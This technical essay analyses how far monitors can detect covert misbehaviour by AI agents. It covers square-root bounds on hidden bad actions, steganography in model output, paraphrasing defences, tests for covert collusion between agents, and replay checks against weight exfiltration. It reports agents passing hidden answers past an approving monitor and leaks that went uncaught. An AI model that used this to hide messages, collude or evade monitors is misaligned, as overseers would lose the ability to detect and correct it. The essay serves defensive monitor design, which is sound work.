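where σ_B² is the variance of the receiver's noise and σ₀² is the variance of what remains after the warden's subtraction. That remainder consists of the warden's own receiver noise and whatever error it makes in estimating the public part. If the two are equal, the limit is twice what it would be with perfect subtraction. Ahmadi and colleagues also proved that sending the signal in rare bursts cannot raise the limit.

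Unexplained variation affects the limit most when it is largest. If its variance, σ₀², changes over time, the limit grows with the square root of the sum of σ₀⁴. If the variance is three times its usual level for a tenth of the time, that tenth contributes half of the sum, and reducing the variance to its usual level during that time would cut the limit by 25%.

By analogy, an agent's monitor can lower the limit on hidden misbehaviour by learning which actions a task normally requires. This reduces the constant factor, but the amount that can be hidden still grows with the square root of the agent's total activity. The theorem also requires the remaining noise to follow a bell curve whose variance the warden knows. That condition may be hard to meet when the "noise" is the ordinary variation in an agent's work.

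### Where the law breaks down

Some actions never occur under proper behaviour. If Q gives an observation zero probability and P does not, the chi-squared distance is infinite and the limit falls to zero. Wang and colleagues point out that a sender who wants to stay hidden can never use a symbol that produces such an observation. *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (Bouette, Luzzi and Wang, 2024) gives an example in which covert communication is impossible because the noise is uniform over a fixed range, so any added signal will sometimes push the output outside it.

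This exception favours the monitor. If an honest agent would never try to open a certain file, a single attempt proves misbehaviour, however many ordinary actions surround it. Honest agents make mistakes, so the probability that one takes such an action is rarely zero, but a very low probability has nearly the same effect. If honest agents take an action once in a million steps, a budget of 0.1 nat allows fewer than one such action in 10,000 under the formula.

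At the other extreme, the misbehaviour may look exactly like the baseline. The chi-squared distance is then zero and the limit disappears. According to Wang and colleagues, this happens on a radio channel exactly when some mixture of the other symbols produces the same distribution of outputs as silence. A sender can then communicate at a constant rate for ever, and the warden learns nothing. Perfectly secure steganography, the equivalent for hidden messages, requires the sender to know the distribution of innocent covers. Barni, Campisi and colleagues (2023), in *Information Forensics and Security*, note that nobody knows this distribution perfectly for digital media such as photographs.

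An AI agent's misbehaviour only has to match its normal behaviour in what the monitor records, so recording more can restore the limit. For example, if a monitor that counts the files an agent opens also recorded their names, the square-root law could apply where there was no limit before.

The law also fails when the monitor doesn't know the baseline. Che, Bakshi and Jaggi (2013), in *Reliable Deniable Communication*, compared a channel with a known noise level to one whose noise level is fixed but known only to lie within a range. The hidden message could grow only with √n in the first case but in proportion to n in the second, because the warden couldn't tell a signal from a noisier channel.

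Suppose the example monitor's false-alarm rate varies between 0.8% and 1.2% depending on the kind of work, and nobody knows which rate applies to a particular agent. If the true rate is 0.8%, the agent could make 0.68% of its actions bad before its total alarm rate reached 1.2%. That would be about 6,800 bad actions in a million, roughly 90 times the 75 that the square-root law allows when the false-alarm rate is known. Watching the same agent for longer would not help a monitor that only counts alarms. The operator would need to observe honest agents doing the same kind of work to narrow the range.

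### Does the law apply to AI agents?

None of these theorems is about AI agents, and several of their assumptions fit agents poorly. Che and colleagues advise taking even the steganographic results "with a pinch of salt", because different models of what a sender can do lead to different rates.

The most obvious problem is that the proofs cover only independent observations or simple Markov chains. Ker conjectured that the law holds more generally when the influence of past elements fades exponentially, but an agent's actions may not meet that condition, because it may return to a file or a plan after hundreds of steps.

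Dependence among the bad actions alone does not help the agent hide. Wang and colleagues prove that, if the baseline observations are independent, misbehaviour with any pattern supplies at least as much evidence as the same average misbehaviour without one. Dependence in the baseline is harder to deal with, because if false alarms tend to cluster, the number of alarms from honest agents will vary more than the formula assumes, and a monitor that only counts alarms will miss more misbehaviour.

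The theorems also assume that the monitor knows both P and Q. A real monitor has to guess what misbehaviour looks like, so more could go undetected than the theorems imply. Uncertainty about ε makes little difference. Averaging the likelihood ratio over 20 candidate values, as an e-process can, loses at most 4.3 bits of evidence compared with using the best one. For a monitor that needs 10 bits, this raises the number of bad actions before detection by at most about 20%, because that number grows with the square root of the bits required. Not knowing when the misbehaviour happens matters more. Ahmadi and colleagues cite a result showing that when a sender secretly picks one of T time slots, the limit rises from the order of √n to at most the order of √(n log T).

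Other differences favour the monitor. The agent would have to estimate how its actions look to the monitor and how many of them the monitor will pool. It would also have to misbehave at unpredictable moments, which the task may not permit. If the monitor is looking for theft and only 10,000 of an agent's million actions involve payments, the other 990,000 don't help to hide it, and the limit falls from 450 bad actions to 45.

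Total harm depends on how the effects of bad actions add up, as well as on how many there are. If each bad action steals the same small sum, total losses also grow with √n, and the average loss over all the agent's actions falls towards zero as it does more work. But stolen records may become more valuable in combination. If harm grew with the square of the number of bad actions, it would rise in proportion to the agent's total activity, even though the square-root law held.

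Research on attacks against automated systems measures harm more directly. In 2017, Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta studied an attacker who tampers with the signals that control a physical process. They derived bounds on how much the attacker can degrade the system's performance while keeping the evidence per time step below a fixed level, whatever detector the operator uses. If the controller's prediction errors follow a bell curve, a limit of 0.01 nats per step allows their variance to increase by about 21%. A monitor that accumulates evidence at this rate would still collect 10 bits in about 700 steps.

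Franzmeyer and colleagues' *Illusory Attacks* (2024) applies a similar constraint to attacks on policies trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker alters what the policy observes, but the relative entropy between attacked and normal runs is capped. Attacks within the cap could still lower the policy's rewards. The results from both settings show that attacks can do real damage even when their detectability is limited. They do not measure what a misbehaving agent could do, because in both settings the system is the victim of the attack.

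### One decisive act

The square-root law is most useful against misbehaviour that needs many steps, such as gradual theft or persistent underperformance. It offers little protection when one act can do all the damage, such as deleting the only backup of a database, because a limit of 45 bad actions still allows that act.

A single bad act is also easy to hide among many others. If one of an agent's 10,000 actions is bad and could be any of them, then ε is 1/10,000 and the total evidence is about χ²/(2n) nats, or 0.0025 bits for the example monitor. The monitor has a 60% chance of flagging the bad act, but it also raises about 100 false alarms over the whole run. As in the earlier example, the chance that any one flagged action is the bad one is far below 50%.

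Pooling evidence over a longer run makes a single harmful act, such as deleting a backup, harder to detect, because each further proper action adds false alarms but no more misbehaviour. Random audits would find the act only if they sampled it, and possibly after the damage was done. The monitor therefore needs strong evidence from the act itself, before it takes effect. An operator can arrange this by restricting the agent's permissions so that proper work never involves deleting a backup. An attempt to delete one would then almost never occur under the baseline, and the system could block it at once.

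## Can a hidden message leave no trace in the text?

Text that carries a hidden message can have exactly the same distribution as text that doesn't. A monitor that reads only the text then gets no evidence of the message, however much it reads. By contrast, when an agent spreads misbehaviour thinly across many actions, each action still leaves a little evidence, which a monitor can add up. Language models come close to meeting the conditions for hiding messages without changing the distribution of the text.

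### The prisoners and the warden

In 1983 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described two prisoners who want to plan an escape. They are allowed to write to each other, but a warden reads every letter and will send them to a stricter prison at the first sign of a hidden message.

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's problem as a hypothesis test. Innocent letters follow a distribution Q, and letters with a hidden message follow P. The warden knows both distributions and how the hiding works, but not the secret key that the prisoners share. Cachin calls the system ε-secure if

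D(Q‖P) ≤ ε

and perfectly secure if ε is zero, which means that P and Q are identical. Because Q comes first, this is the average evidence of innocence that an innocent letter provides. By the data-processing inequality, a warden with false-alarm rate α and miss rate β must satisfy

α log₂[α / (1 − β)] + (1 − α) log₂[(1 − α) / β] ≤ ε

with ε in bits. A warden who must never accuse an innocent prisoner has an α of zero, and the condition becomes β ≥ 2 to the power −ε. With one bit of divergence, this warden misses at least half of the hidden messages.

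Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, derives a limit on the AUC of any monitor that reads only messages. Here the AUC is the probability that a message-bearing text looks more suspicious than an innocent one. With ε in nats,

AUC ≤ ½ + √(ε/2)

This follows because the AUC can exceed one half by at most the total variation distance, which Pinsker's inequality bounds in terms of the divergence. A divergence of 0.02 nats (0.029 bits) limits the AUC to 0.60. By Cachin's condition, a monitor at that divergence catches at most 2% of hidden messages if it never raises a false alarm, and at most 4.4% if it flags 1% of innocent texts.

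These limits apply to a single text. Evidence from independent texts adds up, so at 0.029 bits per text it reaches 10 bits after about 350 texts. A sender whose imitation is slightly imperfect is therefore subject to the square-root law, but if the imitation is perfect, the total evidence stays at zero.

### When a perfect match is possible

Wang and Moulin (2007), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, studied systems in which the message-bearing text has exactly the same distribution as innocent text, so no statistical test can reliably detect the message. The sender must know the innocent distribution precisely and share a secret with the receiver. Innocent text must also vary, because a sender with only one acceptable text can't encode a message in the choice of text. The hidden message can't contain more bits than the entropy of the innocent text, which is the average number of bits needed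 to specify which text the sender chose.

A language model computes the probability of every possible next token, so whoever runs the model can know the distribution of its ordinary output exactly. Natural language also allows many ways to phrase things. Researchers have used these two facts to build perfectly secure systems for hiding messages in language model output. These systems require the sender and receiver to share a key.

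An agent acting alone is less able to hide a message without a trace than a person running the model. The agent's model computes the probabilities, but software outside the model picks each token at random, and an agent that only writes text cannot control that choice. The agent may also lack a secret key shared with its receiver. An operator can help preserve both limits by restricting access to the sampling software and to private storage that several agents share.

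Cachin also warned that a proof of security holds only if its model of innocent text is accurate. A message encrypted with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message, looks exactly like random bits. It is perfectly secure where random bits are normal, "but no warden would allow the prisoners to use one-time pad encryption!" Similarly, a model that perfectly imitates its own usual style will still look suspicious if the monitor expected a short table of figures.

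Cryptographers often settle for computational security, which requires only that no monitor with a realistic amount of computing power can tell the two kinds of text apart. This lets a short key protect a long message. The relative entropy may then be large enough that a monitor with unlimited computing power would easily detect the message, even though a realistic monitor does no better than chance. An upper limit based on relative entropy still holds, but it greatly overstates what the realistic monitor can achieve.

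### What current models can do

The theorems describe an ideal sender, and most models are far from ideal. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Zolkowski and colleagues, which found that models could reason in simple codes when told to, but did worse as the text became longer or more complex. The paper calls these abilities "nascent".

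Later measurements are harder to summarise in one figure. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked three smaller models to hide short messages in 7,200 ordinary-looking replies, following six rules. Most earlier studies counted a success when a second model recovered the message. This study scored hiding and recovery separately, using a program to check whether the message was in the text.

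The program found 168 messages that the receiving model had missed. It also found 706 texts in which the sender had represented the message in a way its instructions didn't specify. Gemini-3.5-Flash wrote 675 of these, or 28% of its texts, compared with 1% for Claude-Haiku-4.5 and 0.3% for GPT-5.4-mini. The matches are unlikely to be due to chance, because the same checks found none in 1,500 texts paired with unrelated messages.

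The models differed just as much at reading hidden messages. Given the same 158 texts and the rule that the sender had followed, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT 19 and Claude one. On a separate set of 72 texts, Claude's score rose from 5 to 57 when it was told how to extract the hidden symbols. A monitor's failure to decode a text is therefore poor evidence that the text contains no hidden message, even when the monitor knows the rule.

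Recovery rates can also overstate how accurately a message was decoded. When the researchers changed one character of the hidden message in 58 texts, Gemini still returned the original message in 44 cases and the new one in only four. It may have been correcting what looked like a spelling mistake. When they replaced the whole message, it returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases. All these counts measure whether messages got through, not whether a monitor would have noticed them.

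In *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a monitor reviewed the updates one AI agent sent to another. In each round of a simulated task, the first agent knew which of four possible answers was correct and had instructions to keep it confidential. The second agent read the first agent's routine update and chose an answer, and both then learned whether the choice was right. The researchers gave them no code for passing the answer. After 60 rounds, pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents reached 98.8% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing, and the monitor approved all the final updates. By Fano's inequality, which relates accuracy to information, each update carried about 1.9 of the 2 bits needed to identify the answer.

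GPT-5.6 Terra reached 96.2%, but other senders did much worse with the same receiver. Claude Opus 5 averaged 36.9%, and GPT-5.6 Luna stayed near chance. The monitor rejected most of the final updates from Claude Sonnet 5.

The wording of the updates depended on the answer, so this was not perfect steganography. The monitor judged each update separately, without the agents' history, and therefore couldn't learn what the wording had come to mean. With only its latest eight rounds of history, the receiver still answered 95.6% of the final questions correctly. A monitor that kept those rounds, including the outcomes, would have had the same material to learn from.

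### Does paraphrasing remove the message?

One defence is to have another model paraphrase each message before it reaches the receiver. In 2023, Roger and Greenblatt estimated that paraphrasing limited the hiding schemes they had built to about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key would take about 85 kilobytes, or roughly 14,000 words. The estimate applied only to those schemes and paraphrasers, and later work has shown that it isn't a general limit. Denamganaï cites a 2025 study by Mathew and colleagues in which one-bit messages got through more than 90% of the time when the sender had optimised its strategy against paraphrasers.

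Paraphrasing cannot remove hidden information carried by a message's meaning. Denamganaï defines an ideal paraphraser as one that keeps a message's meaning and chooses new wording without regard to the old. If M is the meaning and X the public context, the hidden information that remains after paraphrasing is at most H(M | X), the entropy of the meaning given the context. For example, if a sender could truthfully mention any one of eight equally natural facts, the choice of fact can carry up to 3 bits through any amount of rewording.

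Anwar and colleagues tested this on summaries of loan applications. They trained a model to hide one fact about each applicant in six ways, two each using formatting, word choice and meaning. The same model then predicted a decision that depended on the hidden fact. One paraphraser lightly reworded the summaries, and they instructed another to disrupt every possible hidden channel. The table gives the accuracy of the predictions.

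| Where the fact was hidden | Original text | Light paraphrase | Aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting, first method | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Formatting, second method | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| Word choice, first method | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Word choice, second method | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Meaning, first method | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Meaning, second method | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The light paraphraser fully removed only one of the six channels. The aggressive one disrupted all four that used formatting or word choice, but it also damaged the legitimate content of 16% of the summaries the researchers checked. In one case it turned annual expenses into monthly ones without changing the figure, a twelvefold error. Neither paraphraser had much effect on the channels that used meaning.

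These results also weaken a test that Anthropic used to look for encoded reasoning in its model Claude Opus 4.6. The test trains one copy of a base model on the original reasoning and another on a paraphrase of it. If both copies perform equally well, the original performance presumably didn't depend on a hidden code. Anwar and colleagues object that the code may have survived the paraphrasing, so that both copies learned from it. If the copy trained on the paraphrase does worse, the paraphraser may have damaged the reasoning itself. They acknowledge that they planted their six codes deliberately, and that codes that arise on their own in training might be easier to disrupt.

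Dineen and colleagues found that paraphrasing disrupted communication between pairs that had already learned to understand each other. But when a paraphraser reworded every update from the first round onwards, all three pairs tested still learned to communicate.

### Comparing the intended reader with an outsider

If the text shows no trace of a hidden message, a monitor has to look at the text's effect on its readers. A hidden message normally serves a purpose, so it should eventually change how well its reader performs. Anwar and colleagues therefore compare a receiver, which can decode the message, with a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that can't.

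Both readers attempt the same task, with and without the message Z. If U is the best expected score a reader can achieve, the usable information in the message is the improvement that it brings:

I = U(with Z) − U(without Z)

The steganographic gap is the receiver's improvement minus the sentinel's, and dividing it by the receiver's improvement gives the normalised gap:

gap = I(receiver) − I(sentinel)

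normalised gap = 1 − I(sentinel) / I(receiver)

Suppose the receiver and the sentinel each answer 40% of a set of coding questions correctly without the message. With it, the receiver answers 90% correctly and the sentinel 55%. The receiver improves by 50 percentage points and the sentinel by 15, so the gap is 35 points and the normalised gap is 0.70. This means that about 70% of the message's usefulness is available only to the receiver, who knows the code.

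If a weaker sentinel scores 20% alone and 75% with the same message, its improvement is 55 points and the gap is −5. A real code can therefore go undetected when a weak sentinel gains more from the plain content than the receiver does.

We can apply the same formula to Dineen and colleagues' results. A copy of the receiver with no history of working with the sender scored 26.2% on the original updates, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The receiver improved on guessing by 73.8 points and the copy by 1.2, which gives a normalised gap of 0.98. The monitor that read those updates one at a time had approved them all.

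Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase when a text is processed, for example by decryption. Encrypting a message doesn't reduce the mutual information between the original message and the encrypted text together with its key, but it can make the text useless to a reader without the key. The gap also measures how useful the information is rather than how much of it there is, so one decisive bit can produce a larger gap than a thousand irrelevant bits.

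#### Experiments on the gap

Because current models are poor at steganography, Anwar and colleagues had to simulate much of it. In the simplest experiment, they showed the receiver a model's original reasoning and gave the sentinel a version with some words in cipher. As the share of words in cipher rose from none to all, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1. With a weaker sentinel, the gap started below zero, as in the example above.

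A second experiment used models trained to track a series of coin flips using code words. The normalised gap was 0.92 when the sentinel shared none of the receiver's code words, 0.29 when it shared some of them, and about zero when the two models were identical. Letting the sentinel reason for longer reduced the gap, because it began to work out the code.

The third experiment came closer to covert misbehaviour. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 2,000 to 6,000 examples of reasoning in cipher, for a task that required it to insert a backdoor into a program. Its advantage in recovering the backdoor's secret trigger from the reasoning grew with the number of examples. Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 had smaller gaps than those based on GPT-5, so GPT-5 was the worse sentinel here despite being more capable. A sentinel from the same model family may share tendencies that help it decipher the reasoning.

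On the loan summaries, the gap was positive for all six hidden channels, including the two based on meaning, which paraphrasing had failed to remove. It ranged from 27 to 52 percentage points. Part of the largest gap arose because the summaries were in a style unfamiliar to the sentinel. When the sentinel first rewrote them in its own style, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, cutting the gap from 52 points to about 35.

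#### What the gap requires

A gap shows that the receiver can use something the sentinel can't, but it doesn't show that anybody hid it on purpose. The sentinel may be unfamiliar with the style, for example. Anwar and colleagues recommend trying several sentinels, because a gap that persists with highly capable ones is stronger evidence of a code.

The auditor must also choose the right task. In one experiment, ciphered reasoning produced almost no gap when the task was to predict an answer, because the numbers were still legible. The same reasoning produced a large gap when the task was to detect whether it contained a remark about the model being tested. The auditor must also know the correct answers and be able to replay the message safely to both readers.

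A receiver that suspects an audit can close the gap by deliberately performing badly. It could also wait until the audit is over before acting on the message. Anwar and colleagues regard this delay as the main security weakness of their approach. They argue that deliberate underperformance is harder than it sounds, because the receiver has to match a sentinel whose ability it may not know.

### Listening between agents

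Denamganaï's method, published in October 2026, examines what an agent did after receiving a message and tests whether the exact wording mattered, so it needs no separate audit task. If the wording contains a code, rewording the message should change the behaviour of the intended partner but not that of an outsider in the same position.

The outsider is a fresh copy of the partner's model with the same role and public history, but without the partner's private instructions, memory or notes. The test replays a logged moment to each of them several times, with the original message and with a paraphrase. The total variation distance between the actions that follow the two versions measures how closely each agent was listening to the wording. Partner-outsider positive listening, or PoPLi, is the difference:

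PoPLi = TV(partner) − TV(outsider)

Suppose the partner lowers its price in 90% of replays of the original message and in 50% after the paraphrase. With only two possible actions, the distance is the difference between these rates, 0.40. If the outsider lowers its price in 30% and 35% of replays, its distance is 0.05, and PoPLi is 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35. Each version gets only a few replays, so chance alone produces some distance. Denamganaï estimates this chance distance by replaying the unchanged message twice, and subtracts it.

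The experiment used a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers, all running on DeepSeek v4-flash. In some markets, two sellers had private instructions to collude using a code in the wording of one seller's messages. A monitor, Claude Haiku 5.5, read every seller's messages and judged whether any were colluding.

| Market | PoPLi (95% interval) | Markets flagged by the monitor |
|---|---|---|
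| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 9 of 10 |
| Shared reward, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 10 of 10 |
| Shared reward, intention stated openly | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 10 of 10 |
| Shared reward, hidden code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 6 of 10 |
| Hidden code, stated intention agrees with it | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 9 of 10 |
| Hidden code, stated intention contradicts it | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | 9 of 10 |

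The last two rows come from different hours in the same ten markets. PoPLi was clearly positive wherever there was a code and close to zero everywhere else. The monitor flagged nearly everything, because the other sellers talked openly about minimum prices. It flagged fewer markets with only a hidden code than markets with no collusion, so an alarm was evidence against a code, with a value of log₂(0.6/0.9), or about −0.6 bits. Ten markets of each kind are too few to make that figure reliable. When the monitor read only messages from the seller sending the code, it answered "no" every time.

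PoPLi detects the use of a private code, which isn't the same as collusion. In the second row, the two sellers had a financial reason to cooperate but sent only neutral messages, and the test correctly found no code. PoPLi also can't detect codes based on meaning. Denamganaï proves that if both agents respond only to a message's meaning, PoPLi is zero under an ideal paraphraser, whatever the agents are doing. The steganographic gap did detect such codes in the loan summaries, so an auditor who can define a suitable task has reason to use both measures. PoPLi would probably also miss some of what Dineen and colleagues' agents learned to convey through a paraphraser, since that information must have survived rewording.

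The experiment was an easy case in other respects. A script wrote the sender's messages, the partner was explicitly told to follow the code, and neither seller knew about the test. Agents that expected the test could check whether a message was genuine before acting on it. The test might also miss a code that copies of the same model understand without instructions, because the outsider would understand it just as well as the partner does.

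### A proposed frontier for detecting collusion

When agents belong to different companies, an auditor may be unable to replay their private prompts and must rely on visible messages, tool calls and timings. In *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, Ghanem (August 2026) proposes to measure how much hidden communication such an auditor could miss. Ghanem predicts a "detection-capacity frontier", a rate of hidden bits per round below which no monitor of visible behaviour does better than chance. The experiments would locate this frontier by letting colluding agents repeatedly adapt their code to a detector that combines several signals. The paper labels all results in its tables as illustrative placeholders, so they are not evidence of where the frontier lies.

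The theory also leaves open whether a fixed frontier exists. If the imitation is perfect, an agent can send hidden information at a steady rate forever without being detected, but under the square-root law that rate must fall towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

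## What happens when leaked bits are measured on running models?

A monitor that sees only the text gets no evidence from output that perfectly imitates ordinary responses. On a server that runs a language model, the monitor can also have the random numbers used to pick each token. Those numbers almost completely determine an honest response, so little can be hidden in it. Researchers have used this fact to study how somebody could steal a model's weights by smuggling them out of a data centre inside ordinary responses. They measured how fast the bits leak and how fast the evidence builds up.

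In these studies, an attacker has compromised the server and controls the software that picks the tokens, while the model itself does nothing wrong. A scheming model that hid a message in its own choice of words would pass the check described below, because a trusted copy of the same model would choose the same words. The measured rates therefore don't apply to such a model, but researchers can still use the same method of setting a baseline from trusted data, adding up the evidence, and comparing it with the number of bits that have leaked.

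### Replaying a response with the same random numbers

To choose the next token, a language model first gives every possible token a score. In the most common method, the server then adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. Anyone with the model, the prompt and the seed can therefore recompute which token the server should have picked, a method called fixed-seed replay. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this lets a monitor check any logged request later. Replay is often three to five times as fast as generating the response, because the monitor can process all the tokens in parallel.

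Replay isn't exact, because computers round when they add. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. This numerical noise changes which token is picked only when two tokens are almost tied. Suppose one token leads by 0.001 on the trusted copy, and noise on the server shifts the gap by 0.002 in the other token's favour. The two machines then pick different tokens without any tampering. The rate of these benign mismatches is the monitor's baseline.

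Karvonen and colleagues report in summary that over 98% of tokens match, but the rate varied with the equipment. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, it was about 99% across two types of chip and two software packages. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it was 99.9% on identical equipment, 97% when the server used another type of chip and 95% when it used other software. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Small numerical differences can change which parts a token goes through, which can produce much larger differences in the scores.

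Even when the server used the wrong seed, 76% to 85% of tokens matched, because one candidate for the next token is usually much more probable than the others. For Llama-3.1-8B, a mismatch gave about 4.6 bits of evidence that the seed was wrong (log₂(0.24/0.01)), while a match gave 0.4 bits of evidence that it was right.

Developers can remove much of the noise on fixed hardware by using software that always adds numbers in the same order. If they removed all of it, a single mismatch would prove that something had gone wrong. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical tests to still be needed, because real services use a mix of different chips and different software.

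### How much can a response carry past the check?

In 2025, researchers used fixed-seed replay to derive a limit on theft. They described the theft as a game:

1. A referee draws a random string of n bits, which stands for the weights.
2. The adversary on the server sees the string and the seed, and sends out a response of limited length.
3. The monitor replays the response and either flags it or lets it through.
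4. An accomplice outside reads the response and tries to reconstruct the string.

The adversary wins if the response gets through and the accomplice recovers every bit. The game assumes that the monitor and the logs are secure, that the adversary can't predict which responses the monitor will replay, and that data can't leave by another route, such as the timing of responses.

If the monitor would accept N different responses to a prompt, a response can carry at most log₂ N bits. Suppose noise leaves one acceptable token at 98% of positions and two at the other 2%, which is roughly what the researchers observed. A response can then carry an average of 0.02 bits per token, or 10 bits over 500 tokens. The monitor would accept about 1,024 versions of such a response, so the chance of conveying a random 20-bit string is at most 1,024/2²⁰, or one in 1,024. This limit holds for any code, even if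 the accomplice knows the seed and has the model's exact probabilities.

The researchers estimated the limit for four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check limited an adversary to sending less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum amount of information. That would slow a theft by a factor of more than 200, so a two-day theft would take over a year.

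The factor of 200 depends on what counts as the maximum. It assumes a maximum of about 17 bits per token, enough to specify any token in the vocabulary, and 0.5% of that is 0.09 bits. But text that carried 17 bits per token would be gibberish, which a much simpler monitor would notice. In Karvonen and colleagues' measurements, ordinary text from the same model averaged 0.27 nats (0.39 bits) of surprise per token, which is about the most a message could carry without changing the distribution of the text. Replay therefore lowers the upper limit by a factor of four or five for an adversary who already has to write normal-looking text.

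#### How often does the check flag honest tokens?

The researchers give a false-positive rate of under 0.01% for their main result, but elsewhere they use a threshold that flags 1% of honest tokens as an illustration. Later tests by another group, which applied the same type of check to honest responses from Llama-3.2-3B, are consistent with the lower figure. In one comparison, 98.4% of streams of 250 responses contained at least one flagged token, which implies that about four of the 250 original responses had one. If each of those four had exactly one, the rate was 0.008% of the 52,367 tokens. At a rate of 1%, nearly nine in ten responses would have contained a flagged token.

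At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, a billion honest tokens would produce 100,000 flags. This count excludes tokens in the milder "suspicious" category, which could make up as much as 0.5% of honest output. The researchers let each operator decide how to combine flags over time.

### Pooling evidence across responses

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) combines the evidence with an e-process, so the monitor can check after every response and still control its false-alarm rate.

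A mismatch alone is weak evidence of tampering, because 41% to 87% of honest responses contained at least one, depending on the model. The monitor therefore also measures the margin by which the expected token's score exceeded the next highest. Noise changed roughly 10% to 40% of honest tokens where this margin was smallest but fewer than 0.1% where it was widest, so a mismatch at a wide margin is much stronger evidence.

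The researchers set up the monitor separately for each model:

1. They used 125 honest responses to choose seven margin thresholds, starting at zero.
2. They used another 125 to estimate how often an honest response contains a mismatch above each threshold. Because the sample is small, the monitor uses a cautious upper limit on each rate.
3. The monitor keeps a running score for each threshold. The scores start at 1. A response that contains such a mismatch can raise the score, and one that doesn't can lower it.
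4. The monitor averages the seven scores and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200.

A threshold of 200 equals 7.6 bits of evidence. If the upper limits are correct, Ville's inequality keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1/200, or 0.5%. The researchers allow another 0.5% for the chance that a limit is too low, for a total of 1%. Averaging the seven scores loses at most log₂ 7, or 2.8 bits, of evidence compared with knowing the best threshold in advance.

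The small calibration set weakens the monitor more. If none of the 125 honest responses contained a mismatch at a wide margin, the monitor must still allow for a true rate of up to 5.6%. Under the paper's rule for updating the scores, such a mismatch then adds at most 3.2 bits, although it may be far rarer in honest responses and therefore much stronger evidence of misbehaviour.

#### When the adversary doesn't know the seed

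The tests used 250 further prompts from real conversations. For each model, the researchers collected honest and tampered responses to the same prompts, and resampled them to make 1,000 streams of 250 responses of each kind. The first adversary knew the model, the prompt, the scores and how the monitor worked, but not the seed, so it couldn't tell which token the monitor expected.

The monitor caught this adversary in every stream and raised no false alarms. The last column below estimates how much had leaked by then as the leak rate times the median number of responses times the average length of an honest response.

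| Model | Benign mismatches (share of tokens) | Leak rate (bits per token) | Median responses before alarm | Estimated bits leaked by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 0.10 | 6 | 130 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 0.16 | 10 | 500 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 0.18 | 9 | 740 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 0.12 | 14 | 470 |

On three of the four models, more than 256 bits could have leaked before the alarm, enough for a typical encryption key. The leak rates are ideal values, so a real message would probably be somewhat shorter. But the table counts only responses that the monitor replays. If the monitor replayed one response in 100, roughly 100 times as many bits would leak before the alarm.

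For comparison, the researchers tested the 2025 check with an alarm that went off at the first flagged token. With this rule, the check missed this adversary in every stream and raised a false alarm in every honest stream. The check's designers hadn't proposed the rule, but the result shows how badly a per-token check can perform without combining evidence across tokens.

#### When the adversary knows the seed

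The second adversary also knew the seed, so it could work out which token the monitor expected, how large the margin was, and therefore which mismatches would look like noise. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues treat this as a stress test because they don't assume a seed would stay secret on a fully compromised server. They tested three leak rates per model. The table gives the share of streams in which the monitor raised an alarm within 250 responses.

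| Model | Lowest leak rate | Middle leak rate | Highest leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% at 0.007 bits per token | 46% at 0.018 | 100% at 0.036 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% at 0.010 | 0% at 0.024 | 1.7% at 0.046 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.6% at 0.010 | 100% at 0.026 | 100% at 0.047 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% at 0.007 | 0% at 0.017 | 0% at 0.030 |

On Qwen3-32B, the monitor took a median of 30 responses to catch a leak of 0.047 bits per token and 85 to catch one of 0.026. By then, the faster leak had released about 640 bits and the slower one about 990. Under the square-root law, evidence grows with the square of the leak rate, so the slower leak should take 3.4 times as long to detect, but it took 2.8 times as long.

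The monitor never caught the adversary on Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the adversary leaked about 2,100 bits over the 250 responses. That was 0.030 bits per token, a higher rate than the one the monitor always caught on Qwen3-32B. On OLMoE-1B-7B, the adversary could leak about 3,700 bits with only a 1.7% chance of an alarm. Both are mixture-of-experts models with high rates of benign mismatches, including at wide margins, which makes tampering look more like noise. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to conclude that the architecture is the cause, since the models also differ in family and software.

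Watching for longer might not help, because the monitor accumulates evidence only when mismatches are more common than the upper limit from calibration. Suppose 52 of the 125 calibration responses contained a mismatch, which is close to the true rate for Llama-3.2-3B. The upper limit would then be about 56%, so a rise in mismatches from 42% to 55% of responses would supply almost no evidence at that threshold, however long it lasted. Like the earlier radio warden who doesn't know the noise level, this monitor could miss a leak that grows in proportion to total traffic. With 12,500 calibration responses, the upper limit would fall to about 43%.

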